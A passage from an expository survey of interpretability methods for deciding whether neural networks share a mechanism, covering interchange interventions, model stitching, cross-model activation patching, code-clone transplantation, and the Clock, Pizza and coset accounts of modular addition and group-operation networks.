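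Their third experiment compared two tasks within GPT-2. One was to identify parts of speech from examples: after "tree:noun" and "run:verb", the model should label "fluffy" as an adjective. The other was ordinary next-token prediction on text. The two tasks had an average score of 0.48 over all text tokens. The score was clearly higher when the next text token was a closing bracket, a closing quotation mark or sentence-ending punctuation, but no higher than average when it was an article or preposition. Sun and Toneva suggest that the punctuation depends mainly on grammar, while articles and prepositions also depend on meaning.

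The average of 0.48 is hard to interpret. It is higher than the 0.43 average between different sorting algorithms, but it comes from two different tasks in one model. A score from one experiment therefore can't serve as a threshold in another.

### What the scores depend on

The success of the first test doesn't fully validate the second, because Sun and Toneva made the variants differently. A transformer trained from new random weights can implement an algorithm in a very different way from the original, while a copy of GPT-2 with some heads altered has the same circuit, remaining weights and arrangement of parts. Such copies are a narrow sample of the models that could share GPT-2's mechanism.

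A narrow sample of variants tends to make the score too low. If altering the unused heads hardly changed a model's activations, its variants would always be closer to each other than to any other model. Even a model from another seed with exactly the same mechanism could then score 0. In Sun and Toneva's experiment, the high scores within each family show that the samples were not that narrow, but a milder form of this problem could still have lowered the score between families.

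The two pairs with unexplained high scores across families were Pythia-160M with GPT-2 Medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 Small. Sun and Toneva suggest that similar name-mover heads might be responsible. The scores might instead be high because one model's variants were more spread out than the other's, as in the sphere example. Separate results for the two directions would help test this.

The result also depends on which parts a researcher considers unused. Sun and Toneva point out that their method requires only a list of parts the model can do without, not a complete circuit. Such a list is much easier to produce, but parts that are unimportant individually may matter together, like a head and its backup in GPT-2 small. If both were on the list, altering both would change the mechanism the variants are supposed to preserve.

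The choice of alterations also sets the level of detail at which models are compared. If a researcher alters only heads outside the circuit, the variants keep every step inside it. If the researcher also allows changes that preserve only the circuit's final result, models with different intermediate steps can count as the same. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the level depends entirely on which alterations are chosen, and that there is little research on how to choose them.

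Another useful test would compare Pythia models of the same size trained from different seeds. Researchers would first need to establish by other means which of these models share a mechanism on the chosen task. If models that share a mechanism scored as low against each other as GPT-2 and Pythia do, the variants would be too narrow a sample.

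## Exchanging parts between networks

Two networks can have similar activations even if a part of one could not replace the matching part of the other. The direct way to test whether the parts are interchangeable is to exchange them and see whether the networks still work. Software engineers can do the same with code clones by replacing one with the other and running the tests.

### Transplanting a clone

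Many clones are fragments from the middle of a method. They use variables defined only in the surrounding code, so a fragment pasted somewhere else often fails to compile. *Automated Transplantation and Differential Testing for Clones* (Zhang and Kim, 2017) presents Grafter, a tool that moves a clone and adds the code it needs to work in its new location.

Zhang's dissertation illustrates this with an example based on Apache Ant, a tool for building software. The classes `Copy` and `Delete` each contain a loop that splits a list of file patterns at the commas and stores the pieces. `Copy` stores them in a variable called `includes`, and `Delete` stores them in `excludes`, which has a different type. A programmer updates both loops but types a full stop instead of a comma in `Delete`. `Copy` has a test that could reveal such a mistake, but `Delete` has no tests.

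Grafter replaces the loop in `Copy` with the one from `Delete`. In simplified form, the result is:

```java
excludes = new ExcludePatternSet();    // added by Grafter
excludes.set = includes.set;           // added by Grafter

for (String piece : StringUtils.split(patterns, "."))
    excludes.addPattern(piece);        // loop from Delete

includes.set = excludes.set;           // added by Grafter
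```

Grafter writes the added lines, called *stub code*, by listing the variables that the loop uses but doesn't define. It then pairs them with variables in the new surroundings, partly by how similar their names are. For example, it matches `includes` with `excludes`, which differ by two letters. The stub code copies the value of one into the other before the loop runs and copies the result back afterwards.

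Grafter then runs the test for `Copy`, which supplies the patterns `src/*.java, test/*.java`. The test fails because the loop from `Delete` splits this text at the full stops into `src/*`, `java, test/*` and `java`.

Zhang and Kim tried Grafter on 52 pairs of Type-2 and Type-3 clones from three Java projects. In 24 of the pairs, the existing tests covered only one of the two clones. Grafter successfully exchanged 49 pairs, meaning that the code compiled in both directions. It added 6 lines of stub code on average and 33 at most.

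The tool compares the clones' test results and the final values of their variables. To measure how well this works, the researchers planted 361 artificial faults, each in one clone of a pair. Comparing test results revealed 46 percent of the faults, and comparing variable values revealed 64 percent. An older tool that looks for inconsistencies without running the code found 35 percent.

But even before anyone planted a fault, 41 of the 49 pairs differed in at least one value, and 20 differed in a test result. Many of these differences may be intentional, since programmers often copy code to change what it does. Zhang lets the developers decide which are bugs.

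Grafter's stub code can do little more than rename, copy and repack data. In three pairs, the clones' types were too different to convert this way, so Grafter did not exchange them. The study included no Type-4 clones, and Zhang expects that a programmer would have to specify which variables correspond in those. Other transplant tools are less strict. Zhang describes one, µSCALPEL, that adapts the transplanted code by genetic programming, which is automated trial and error guided by tests.

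### Exchanging values with an algorithm

Researchers can make similar exchanges with neural networks, though the comparison with Grafter is an analogy and not a published result. One kind of exchange tests whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task for such tests in which a network receives two pairs of items. The correct output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. An obvious algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, does the same for the second, and compares the two results.

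To test whether a network works this way, a researcher uses an *interchange intervention*:

1. Choose the part of the network that might hold the result for the left pair.
2. Run the network on the items D, E, F, F and save that part's activations. Here the left pair doesn't match.
3. Run the network on A, A, B, C, but overwrite the part with the saved activations.
4. Make the same exchange in the algorithm, and check whether the network gives the same answer.

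Normally the answer to both inputs is "no", because exactly one pair matches in each. After the exchange, the algorithm has "no match" for both pairs, so its answer becomes "yes". If the network's answer also becomes "yes", that is good evidence that it uses the algorithm, because it can't have copied the answer from either run.

The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of exchanges in which the network and the algorithm agree. If they agree on every possible exchange, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, which means it correctly predicts both the network's normal outputs and the effects of changes inside it.

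The result for the left pair may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map* φ, a reversible function that transforms the activations so that each of the algorithm's variables gets its own set of numbers. They apply φ to the activations from both runs, exchange the numbers for one variable, and convert back with φ⁻¹. *Distributed alignment search* trains φ so that the network's answers after an exchange match the algorithm's. In this method, φ is usually linear and amounts to a rotation.

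A researcher can compare two networks by testing the same algorithm on both. This doesn't require pairing their neurons, because each network has its own map to the algorithm.

### Patching a fine-tune into its base model

A fine-tune has the same axes as its base model, so researchers can often move activations between the two without a map. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, did this with Llama-7B and three of its fine-tunes, using a task that requires keeping track of objects in boxes. The prompt says what is in each of seven boxes (the apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q), and the model has to complete "Box F contains the". Two of the fine-tunes had been tuned only on arithmetic but were much better at this task than Llama-7B.

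The researchers first found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. Some heads compute the position of the right object in the prompt and pass it on. Others use that position to find the object and copy its name into the answer. The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model, replacing the output of each remaining head with that head's average output.

| Model | Training after Llama-7B | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
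|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, few weights trained | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights trained | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads had an accuracy of at most 1 percent, so the fine-tunes still used the old circuit. To find out what had improved, Prakash and colleagues used *cross-model activation patching*. They ran a fine-tune, saved the outputs of heads in the circuit, and used them to overwrite the outputs of the same heads in Llama-7B. This made Llama-7B more accurate, mainly by giving it better information about the position of the correct object.

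Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improved the existing mechanism without fundamentally changing it. That fits the patching results but is only part of the explanation. In the table, Goat-7B is 16 points more accurate than Llama-7B, and the old heads alone account for 7 of those points. When the team searched from scratch for circuits in the two arithmetic models, it found 175 heads in each, including most of the original ones. The study also treated every MLP block as part of the circuit, so the test with 72 heads can't show whether fine-tuning changed what those blocks do.

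In the 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, fine-tuning substantially changed which components mattered, but it remained unclear whether the new components carried out the old algorithm. Cross-model patching could help to answer that. A researcher would feed signals from the fine-tuned model's new heads into the later parts of the base model. If the signals still have the right effect there, the information they carry has probably stayed the same.

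### Stitching two networks together

Networks from different seeds have unrelated axes, so activations from one are usually meaningless to the other. *Model stitching* trains a connecting layer to translate between them. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, describe the usual procedure for image classifiers:

1. Cut both networks in two. Keep the first part of one, called the front model, and the last part of the other, called the end model.
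2. Join them with a connecting layer, usually a linear map plus a constant.
3. Train only the connecting layer and leave both networks as they are.
4. Measure how well the combined network does on new images.

If *f* is the front part, *g* the end part and *T* the connecting layer, the combined network computes *g*(*T*(*f*(*x*))). *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) measures how much stitching increases error by taking the combined network's error and subtracting the error of the complete model that *g* came from. If the difference is close to zero, the front part is a good replacement for the layers it displaced.

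The result depends on whether the connecting layer is trained to reproduce the correct labels, the end model's usual outputs, or the end model's usual activations at the cut. Athanasiadis and colleagues consider the first two targets too lenient, because the layer can exploit quirks of the networks to get the right outputs. Matching activations can be too strict, because it penalises differences that would not affect the end model's later layers.

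Earlier studies found that independently trained networks often stitch together well, and took this as evidence that their internal parts are compatible. But Athanasiadis and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Smith and colleagues in which networks could be compatible even when they had learned to use different visual cues.

Suppose one network recognises handwritten digits by their shape, and another, trained on images in which every digit has its own colour, uses only the colour. Just before their outputs, both networks represent the digit they have recognised. A connecting layer can translate the first network's signal for each digit into the second's signal for that digit, and the combined network will be accurate. Its accuracy shows that both networks represent digits, but not that they recognise them in the same way.

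### A stricter stitching test

Athanasiadis and colleagues propose a test that accounts for what each network ignores. They start with random noise and adjust it until the front model's activations at the cut nearly match those for a real image. In the example, the shape network would represent the adjusted noise as a 3, even if it looked nothing like a 3 to a person and the colour network did not represent it as one.

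They then train the connecting layer on these artificial images, using the end model's response to each image as the target. If the end model uses the same cues as the front model, it also classifies the noise as a 3, and the layer learns the right translation. If it uses colour instead, it might classify the noise as a 7. The layer then learns to translate the signal for 3 into the signal for 7, and the combined network fails on ordinary images.

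The researchers found that this test distinguished networks with different cues much better than ordinary stitching did. They also found that ordinary networks and *robust* ones, which are trained on images altered to cause mistakes, were less similar than earlier stitching studies had suggested.

The artificial images are a possible weakness. Two networks might use the same cues in photographs but respond differently to noise that resembles no photograph. A failure therefore shows that the networks ignore different things, but they may still work the same way on ordinary images.

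*Model Alignment Search* (2025) identifies another problem with stitching. The front model's activations may contain information that its own later layers never use. A connecting layer can still pass this information on, so the combined network may succeed because of something that doesn't affect the front model's behaviour. The paper proposes learning one map for each network and exchanging only the part of the activations that affects behaviour. In small recurrent networks that perform numerical tasks, this part needed as few as four dimensions.

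### When the connection does the work

All methods that train a connection share a weakness, because the connection itself might solve the task. In an extreme case of stitching, the front part passes on the raw pixels, the connecting layer does all the classification, and the end part reads off the answer.

Stub code could cause the same problem in a software transplant. Suppose someone added a few lines after the loop from `Delete` that split the original text at the commas and overwrote the result. The test would pass only because the stub code had reimplemented the clone, which a programmer could see by reading the added lines. Grafter largely avoids the problem because its stub code only moves data around, but a tool that adapts code until the tests pass lacks that protection. A trained map is also adjusted until the answers are right, and it may have hundreds of thousands of weights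 that nobody can read like code.

Sutter and colleagues prove how serious this problem can be for causal abstraction. If an alignment map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
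- in every layer, some activations lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

The map can act as a lookup table. Because every input produces distinct activations, the map can match them to the input and return the value of each of the algorithm's variables. After an exchange, the reverse map can output activations that make the network give the same answer as the algorithm. If the assumptions hold for Sun and Toneva's hand-coded transformers, a network that looks for duplicates would align perfectly with an algorithm that sorts the list.

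The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that training would find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained nonlinear maps and tested them on new examples. On the task with two pairs of items, the algorithm's variables had seemed easy to find with linear maps in the early layers and much harder in the third. This difference disappeared with nonlinear maps. Agreement was still above 80 percent in an untrained network with random weights.

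They then tested Pythia models on the John-and-Mary task. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the two names came in the same order both times ("A and B ... A gave to B") or swapped ("A and B ... B gave to A"). The two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task, but two smaller ones didn't. With a nonlinear map, the algorithm aligned perfectly with even untrained versions of all the models. In the largest, a sufficiently complex map gave nearly perfect results throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000.

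These maps had probably memorised facts about particular names, since agreement was low when the researchers trained them on one set of names and tested them on another. Testing on new names, or on other inputs that differ substantially from the training examples, is therefore an important safeguard.

Another option is to limit the map to linear functions. In the largest Pythia model, the results of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance during training, as one would expect if they found a mechanism the model had learned. But some features are not linear, and a linear map can't find those. Linear maps also sometimes agreed with the algorithm more often than the model got the task right, so even they may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, and recommend deciding case by case.

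A useful control is to repeat the exchange with an untrained network. If the result is just as good, the connection between the networks accounts for it, rather than the exchanged part. The software equivalent would be to transplant an empty loop and see whether the test still passes.

### One network, many explanations

Even without a trained map, several explanations can fit one network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to check a very large number of possible explanations. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

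There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations. The table shows two of them.

| *a* | *b* | *a* OR *b* | NOT (*a* AND *b*) | *a* AND NOT *b* | *b* AND NOT *a* | *a* XOR *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One algorithm computes the third and fourth columns and joins them with AND, while the other computes the fifth and sixth and joins them with OR. They produce the same final answers but different intermediate values. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such formulas that a network of this depth could carry out.

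They searched for explanations in two ways. In the first, they listed every possible circuit in the network and ran each one with all other neurons and connections removed. For each circuit that computed XOR perfectly, they looked for ways to label its neurons as logical operations. In the second, they started from two algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for groups of neurons that could hold the algorithms' intermediate values.

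Neither search produced a single answer. They found four kinds of non-uniqueness:

1. **Several circuits reproduce the behaviour.** In this one small network, 85 different circuits computed XOR perfectly.
2. **One circuit has several interpretations.** On average, about 536 sets of labels fitted each circuit, for a total of 45,543.
3. **Several algorithms fit the network.** Both of the algorithms they tried achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy.
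4. **One algorithm fits in several places.** The two algorithms had 159 perfect mappings onto the network's neurons between them.

The second kind can arise in a single neuron. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if a researcher counts any activation above 0.5 as "true", and AND if the cutoff is 1.5. Either label is acceptable as long as the labels of later neurons are consistent with it.

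The team trained networks on various logical operations and found more explanations for larger networks. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median was 38 interpretations in the first search and 8 mappings in the second. With five neurons per layer, the medians were about 910,000 and 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one mapping.

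### Would larger models have the same problem?

These networks are very simple, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so many explanations can easily fit. A language model has to handle far more inputs, which would rule out many of those explanations. The results partly support this objection. When Méloux and colleagues trained a fixed-size network on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, but it showed no clear further drop beyond four operations.

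To test a more realistic case, they trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could search only its last few layers, which had three neurons each, but found 3,209 circuits there that reproduced the behaviour. Any of these could be combined with any working circuit in the earlier layers. This is evidence about circuits, not algorithms, and the part they searched was tiny.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite two explanations of the same model, published by different researchers, that contradict each other although both seemed valid. That model also performed a simple algorithmic task. Nobody has shown that language models have as many competing explanations as the XOR network, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why it would.

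Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. In these experiments, several explanations were often equally simple, and it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different algorithm because it needs one more neuron. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that also account for the parts of the network an explanation leaves out. For example, a circuit that computes XOR on its own may contribute little to the full network's answer.

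### Do explanations need to be unique?

A pragmatic reply is that an engineer may only need to predict what a network will do and know how to change it, and several explanations may serve equally well. Méloux and colleagues mention a recent dispute of this kind over distributed alignment search. Critics objected that an exchange can activate pathways that are normally dormant, and so give a false picture of how the model works. Defenders of the method answered, in part, that researchers can still use the resulting explanations to predict and control the model.

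This is a good reply if the explanations correctly predict new cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation's *accuracy*, how well it fits the data available when it was proposed, from its *fruitfulness*, how well it fits data collected later. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps were accurate on familiar names but failed on new ones, so they would not satisfy a pragmatist either.

The reply is less helpful for comparing networks. Suppose algorithms P and Q both fit network 1, while Q and R both fit network 2. A researcher who tests only Q will find it in both networks and might conclude that they share a mechanism. Another who finds P in the first and R in the second might conclude that they don't. Both have reported their findings correctly, but neither has compared all the algorithms that fit. If the alignment maps are unrestricted, every algorithm for the task fits both networks,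 so finding a shared one is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

Finding one algorithm that fits both networks is therefore not enough. A researcher should test the same list of algorithms on each, including some that ought to fail, and use equally restricted maps for both. If Q fits both networks and its rivals fit neither, the case for a shared mechanism is much stronger. Sun and Toneva's method addresses the same difficulty by comparing sets of implementations instead of relying on one explanation for each network.

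A developer with a narrower purpose may not have to choose between explanations. To find out whether a safety monitor will still work after fine-tuning, the developer can exchange the activations the monitor reads between prompts the model refuses and prompts it answers, first in the original model and then in the fine-tuned one. If the exchange switches refusals on and off in the original but not in the fine-tuned model, the monitor is reading a signal that has lost its effect on refusals, whichever algorithm best describes the rest of the model.

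## A worked case of networks that learn modular addition

Modular addition, written (*a* + *b*) mod *n*, gives the remainder after dividing *a* + *b* by a fixed number *n*. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. Small networks can learn this task perfectly, and researchers can test them on every input because there are only *n*² of them. Researchers have compared the networks' neurons, activations and outputs, but still disagree about whether the networks share an algorithm.

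### Clock and Pizza

A network for this task first converts each number into an *embedding*, a list of values learned in training. Some directions in the embeddings usually arrange the numbers in a circle, with *a* at the point

(cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*n*.

The whole number *k* is the circle's *frequency*. If *k* is 1, the numbers from 0 to *n* − 1 go round the circle once in order. If *k* is 17, each number is 17/*n* of a full turn from the one before. Most networks use several circles with different frequencies.

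Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe two ways to add numbers on such a circle. The *Clock* algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had already reported in a transformer, adds the two angles:

Clock(*a*, *b*) = (cos *w*(*a* + *b*), sin *w*(*a* + *b*)).

This requires multiplication, because cos(*u* + *v*) = cos *u* cos *v* − sin *u* sin *v*. The *Pizza* algorithm only adds the two points:

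Pizza(*a*, *b*) = (cos *wa* + cos *wb*, sin *wa* + sin *wb*).

(Zhong and colleagues use the average of the points, which halves every length but changes nothing else.) The pairs (10, 20) and (0, 30) both add up to 30. With *n* = 59 and frequency 1, the two algorithms give these vectors:

| Pair | Clock vector | Length | Pizza vector | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 20) | (−0.999, −0.053) | 1 | (−0.046, 1.722) | 1.72 |
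| (0, 30) | (−0.999, −0.053) | 1 | (0.001, −0.053) | 0.05 |

The Clock vector is the same for both pairs. The Pizza vectors point in opposite directions along one line through the centre, and the first is about 32 times as long as the second. A Pizza network's answer must therefore depend on the line but not on the direction along it. ReLU neurons can do this by computing absolute values. The line's angle is half of *w*(*a* + *b*), and the network can double it because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t* for any angle *t*.

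The network then scores every possible answer *c* and chooses the highest. The scores are

Clock: cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*).

The Clock and Pizza scores are both highest at the correct answer, but the Pizza scores are all close to zero when *a* and *b* are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. Additional circles solve this problem. One network that Zhong and colleagues studied has circles with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. On these circles, the Pizza vectors for (0, 30) have lengths of 0.87, 0.16 and 0.78.

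### Evidence for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with *n* = 59 and compared two in detail, one with normal attention and one with constant attention. Constant attention gives every position the same weight, so it adds together information from the two numbers.

*The Clock and the Pizza* uses two measures to tell the algorithms apart. *Gradient symmetricity* is the cosine similarity between the effects of small changes to the two embeddings. It should be close to 1 for a Pizza, which depends only on the sum of the embeddings, and lower for a Clock. *Distance irrelevance* is the average spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, divided by the spread among all pairs. It should be low for a Pizza, whose scores depend on that difference.

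| | Constant attention | Normal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91% | 100% |

When the researchers kept a single circle in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula explained 75 percent. They concluded that the two networks used different algorithms. They also mixed the two kinds of attention in varying proportions and found that networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of normal attention rose. Wider networks switched at a higher share.

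"The Clock and the Pizza" doesn't claim that a network's design determines which algorithm it learns. It reports networks that seemed to combine the Clock and Pizza algorithms, and a very wide transformer with normal attention that counted as a Pizza, which took several tries to train. Only 34 percent of the paper's one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers, had clearly circular embeddings.

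### The Chinese Remainder account

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that all these networks approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us replace one large modular problem with several small ones. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, so we can find a sum modulo 91 from its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. If the remainder for 7 is 3, the sum could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If the remainder for 13 is 10, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10.

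This doesn't work exactly for 59, which is prime, but each frequency can still narrow down the answer. Suppose the correct answer is 30. On the circle with frequency 17, its neighbours are 23 and 37, because seven steps of 17 come to 119, one more than two full turns of 59. McCracken and colleagues call such a group of neighbours an *approximate coset*. Because 37 is next to 30 on this circle, it scores 0.99, almost as high as the 1 that 30 scores. But on the circle with frequency 3, 37 scores −0.62, which rules it out.

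They prove that a network needs few frequencies to separate the right answer from the wrong ones. In an idealised network that adds up *m* cosines with random frequencies, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than *δm* with probability at least *ρ* if

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*ρ*)) / (ln(π/*δ*) − 1).

Five frequencies are enough for *n* = 59, a probability of 90 percent and a margin of a tenth of the maximum score. Doubling *n* raises the bound by only about 0.6.

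The team trained transformers and MLPs with one to four layers under many settings. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of *n*, in line with the theorem, except in one-layer MLPs without learned embeddings, which used all of the roughly *n*/2 available. First-layer neurons closely matched a sum of one wave in *a* and one in *b*, and replacing neurons with the fitted waves left accuracy intact over a wide range of settings. With *n* = 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that matched its factors.

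This account is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' results. The Clock and Pizza scores both contain cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), so a network with several circles fits the description whichever algorithm it uses. McCracken and colleagues accept that the circuits can differ in detail, and compare them to versions of breadth-first search, a way of exploring a graph, that differ in whether they store their data in a list or a queue.

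### Discs and doughnuts

Seven months later, a largely overlapping team made the stronger claim that the supposed Clock and Pizza networks use the same geometry and that the original Clock does not arise in practice (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*).

They start from the total that a first-layer neuron computes before applying ReLU, which they model as

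cos(*wa* + *φ*) + cos(*wb* + *ψ*).

The *phases* *φ* and *ψ* determine which values of *a* and *b* activate the neuron most. If they are equal, the total becomes

(cos *wa* + cos *wb*) cos *φ* − (sin *wa* + sin *wb*) sin *φ*.

The brackets contain the two coordinates of the Pizza vector, so a group of such neurons that share a frequency represents all input pairs as points in a flat disc. If the phases are independent, the group keeps all four values cos *wa*, sin *wa*, cos *wb* and sin *wb*, and the points form a *torus*, the surface of a doughnut.

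Neither case allows a Clock, whose neurons would respond directly to *a* + *b*. But the theorem excludes the Clock by assuming that every neuron has this form, so the evidence against the Clock has to come from measurements of real networks.

The most direct measurement used two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one of each kind. In the group of neurons examined in each network, two directions explained over 99 percent of the variance, as they would for a disc. In an MLP that received the two embeddings concatenated, four directions each explained about a quarter of the variance. Zhong and colleagues had noticed that such networks behaved very differently but left them for later work.

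Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 networks of each of four designs: normal attention, constant attention, an MLP that adds the embeddings and an MLP that concatenates them. For every neuron, they recorded the input pair that activated it most. If a neuron's two phases are equal, that pair lies on the line *a* = *b*. They compared the distributions of these pairs across designs using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 for identical distributions. It was 0.03 between the two kinds of attention, and 0.17 and 0.20 between the two kinds of attention and the concatenating MLP.

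In a third test, they counted the connected pieces, loops and enclosed hollows in the shape formed by each group's activations. A disc has one piece and no loops or hollows, while a torus has one piece, two loops and one hollow. Across 100 networks for each design and depth, the first layer usually formed a disc in three of the designs and a torus in the concatenating MLPs.

These results are good evidence that the first layer of a normal-attention network does not compute a pure Clock vector, but they don't show that the two kinds of attention lead to identical computations. According to the paper's appendix, some neurons in the normal-attention networks have an extra term that depends on *a* + *b*, as a Clock's would. Gradient symmetricity also differed strongly between the two kinds, with a discrepancy of 0.78, although it couldn't classify every network. And a direction that explains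 little variance can still affect the output, which is also a problem with CKA.

### Results from 2026

Later work supports parts of both positions. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised networks with concatenated inputs and independent phases almost surely reach perfect accuracy as they become infinitely wide. The torus is therefore a workable solution in its own right.

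*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tested for the Clock and Pizza algorithms in networks trained with several learning rules and *n* = 31. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 in every network, whereas Zhong and colleagues classed a network as a Pizza if it was below 0.6. Adding the Pizza's terms to a description based on ordinary waves explained almost no further variance. These results rule out a Pizza but don't establish a Clock, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that concatenating MLPs also have high distance irrelevance.

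The same paper found a weakness in one of the older tests. The test's formula for the Clock explained 81 percent of the variance in an artificial Pizza, and its formula for the Pizza explained 81 percent in an artificial Clock. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for either mechanism unless the other formula fits clearly worse, as it did for Zhong and colleagues.

Researchers still describe the earlier results in different ways. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) presents Clock and Pizza as distinct algorithms that the Chinese Remainder account later unified. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) cites the Clock and Pizza studies together as evidence that networks place numbers on a circle and turn addition into rotation.

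### The dispute over shuffles

Researchers have disagreed in a similar way about networks that combine shuffles. Five cards can be shuffled into 120 orders. Given two shuffles, the network must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine in this way a *group*, and addition mod *n* is another example.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks solve such tasks by multiplying matrices. Each shuffle has a matrix *ρ*, and multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. To combine shuffles *a* and *b*, the network would score each candidate answer *c* by the sum of the diagonal entries of *ρ*(*a*)*ρ*(*b*)*ρ*(*c*⁻¹), where *c*⁻¹ undoes *c*. The correct answer always scores highest. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations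 and the score is 2 cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), so the Clock is a special case.

In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, the scores predicted from two sets of matrices explained 85 percent of the variance in the actual scores, and discarding the rest did not hurt performance. They also trained networks on seven groups, with four seeds each. Every network seemed to use this algorithm, but different seeds used different sets of matrices. They called this "weak universality".

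*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the same set-up and reached a different conclusion. The team trained 128 networks on shuffles of five cards and 100 on shuffles of six. The only sign of matrix multiplication they found was a simple calculation of whether a shuffle is odd or even. Most neurons instead responded to *cosets*, such as the set of all shuffles that move the first card to fifth place.

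One such neuron checks whether two shuffles, done in turn, move the first card to fifth place. If the first shuffle moves that card to place *j*, and the second moves the card in place *k* to fifth place, this happens exactly when *j* = *k*. The neuron gives the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and subtracts place *k*'s value from place *j*'s. The result is zero exactly when the places match. Twenty-five neurons, one for each combination of starting and final place, are enough to identify any shuffle.

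ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so the neuron doesn't respond to some mismatches. If the coset explanation is right, replacing ReLU with an absolute value should lower the loss, because the neuron would then respond to every mismatch. Stander and colleagues tried this, and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They point out that the matrix explanation doesn't predict this.

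*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both teams had described real properties of the neurons without fully explaining how the neurons work together. In its account, the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors. For five cards, these can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, which the matrices rearrange the way the shuffle rearranges the cards. Neurons built from these vectors both fit the matrix pattern and respond to cosets.

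To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network in less time than it takes to run the network on every input. Across 100 networks trained on shuffles of five items, their own explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45, while the coset explanation never guaranteed more than 0 percent. They note that a low guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, because a better proof might exist. But they also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network in which the coset explanation could not be true, and the results went in the same direction as the original ones.

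About half of the 100 networks remained partly unexplained, although all of them showed both of the earlier patterns. Two networks can therefore pass the same tests for matrices and cosets and still differ in how their neurons combine. This also weakens McCracken and colleagues' conjecture that networks trained on any group will share coset-like circuits, since the networks could all have such circuits and use them differently. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) treats the matrix side of the question mathematically for every finite group.

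### The verdict at each level

Whether two networks that learn modular addition count as the same depends on the level of description. The table combines the results above, and its last column compares networks that concatenate the embeddings with networks that add them or use either kind of attention.

| Level | Normal and constant attention | Adding and concatenating |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | Different, as between any two seeds | Different |
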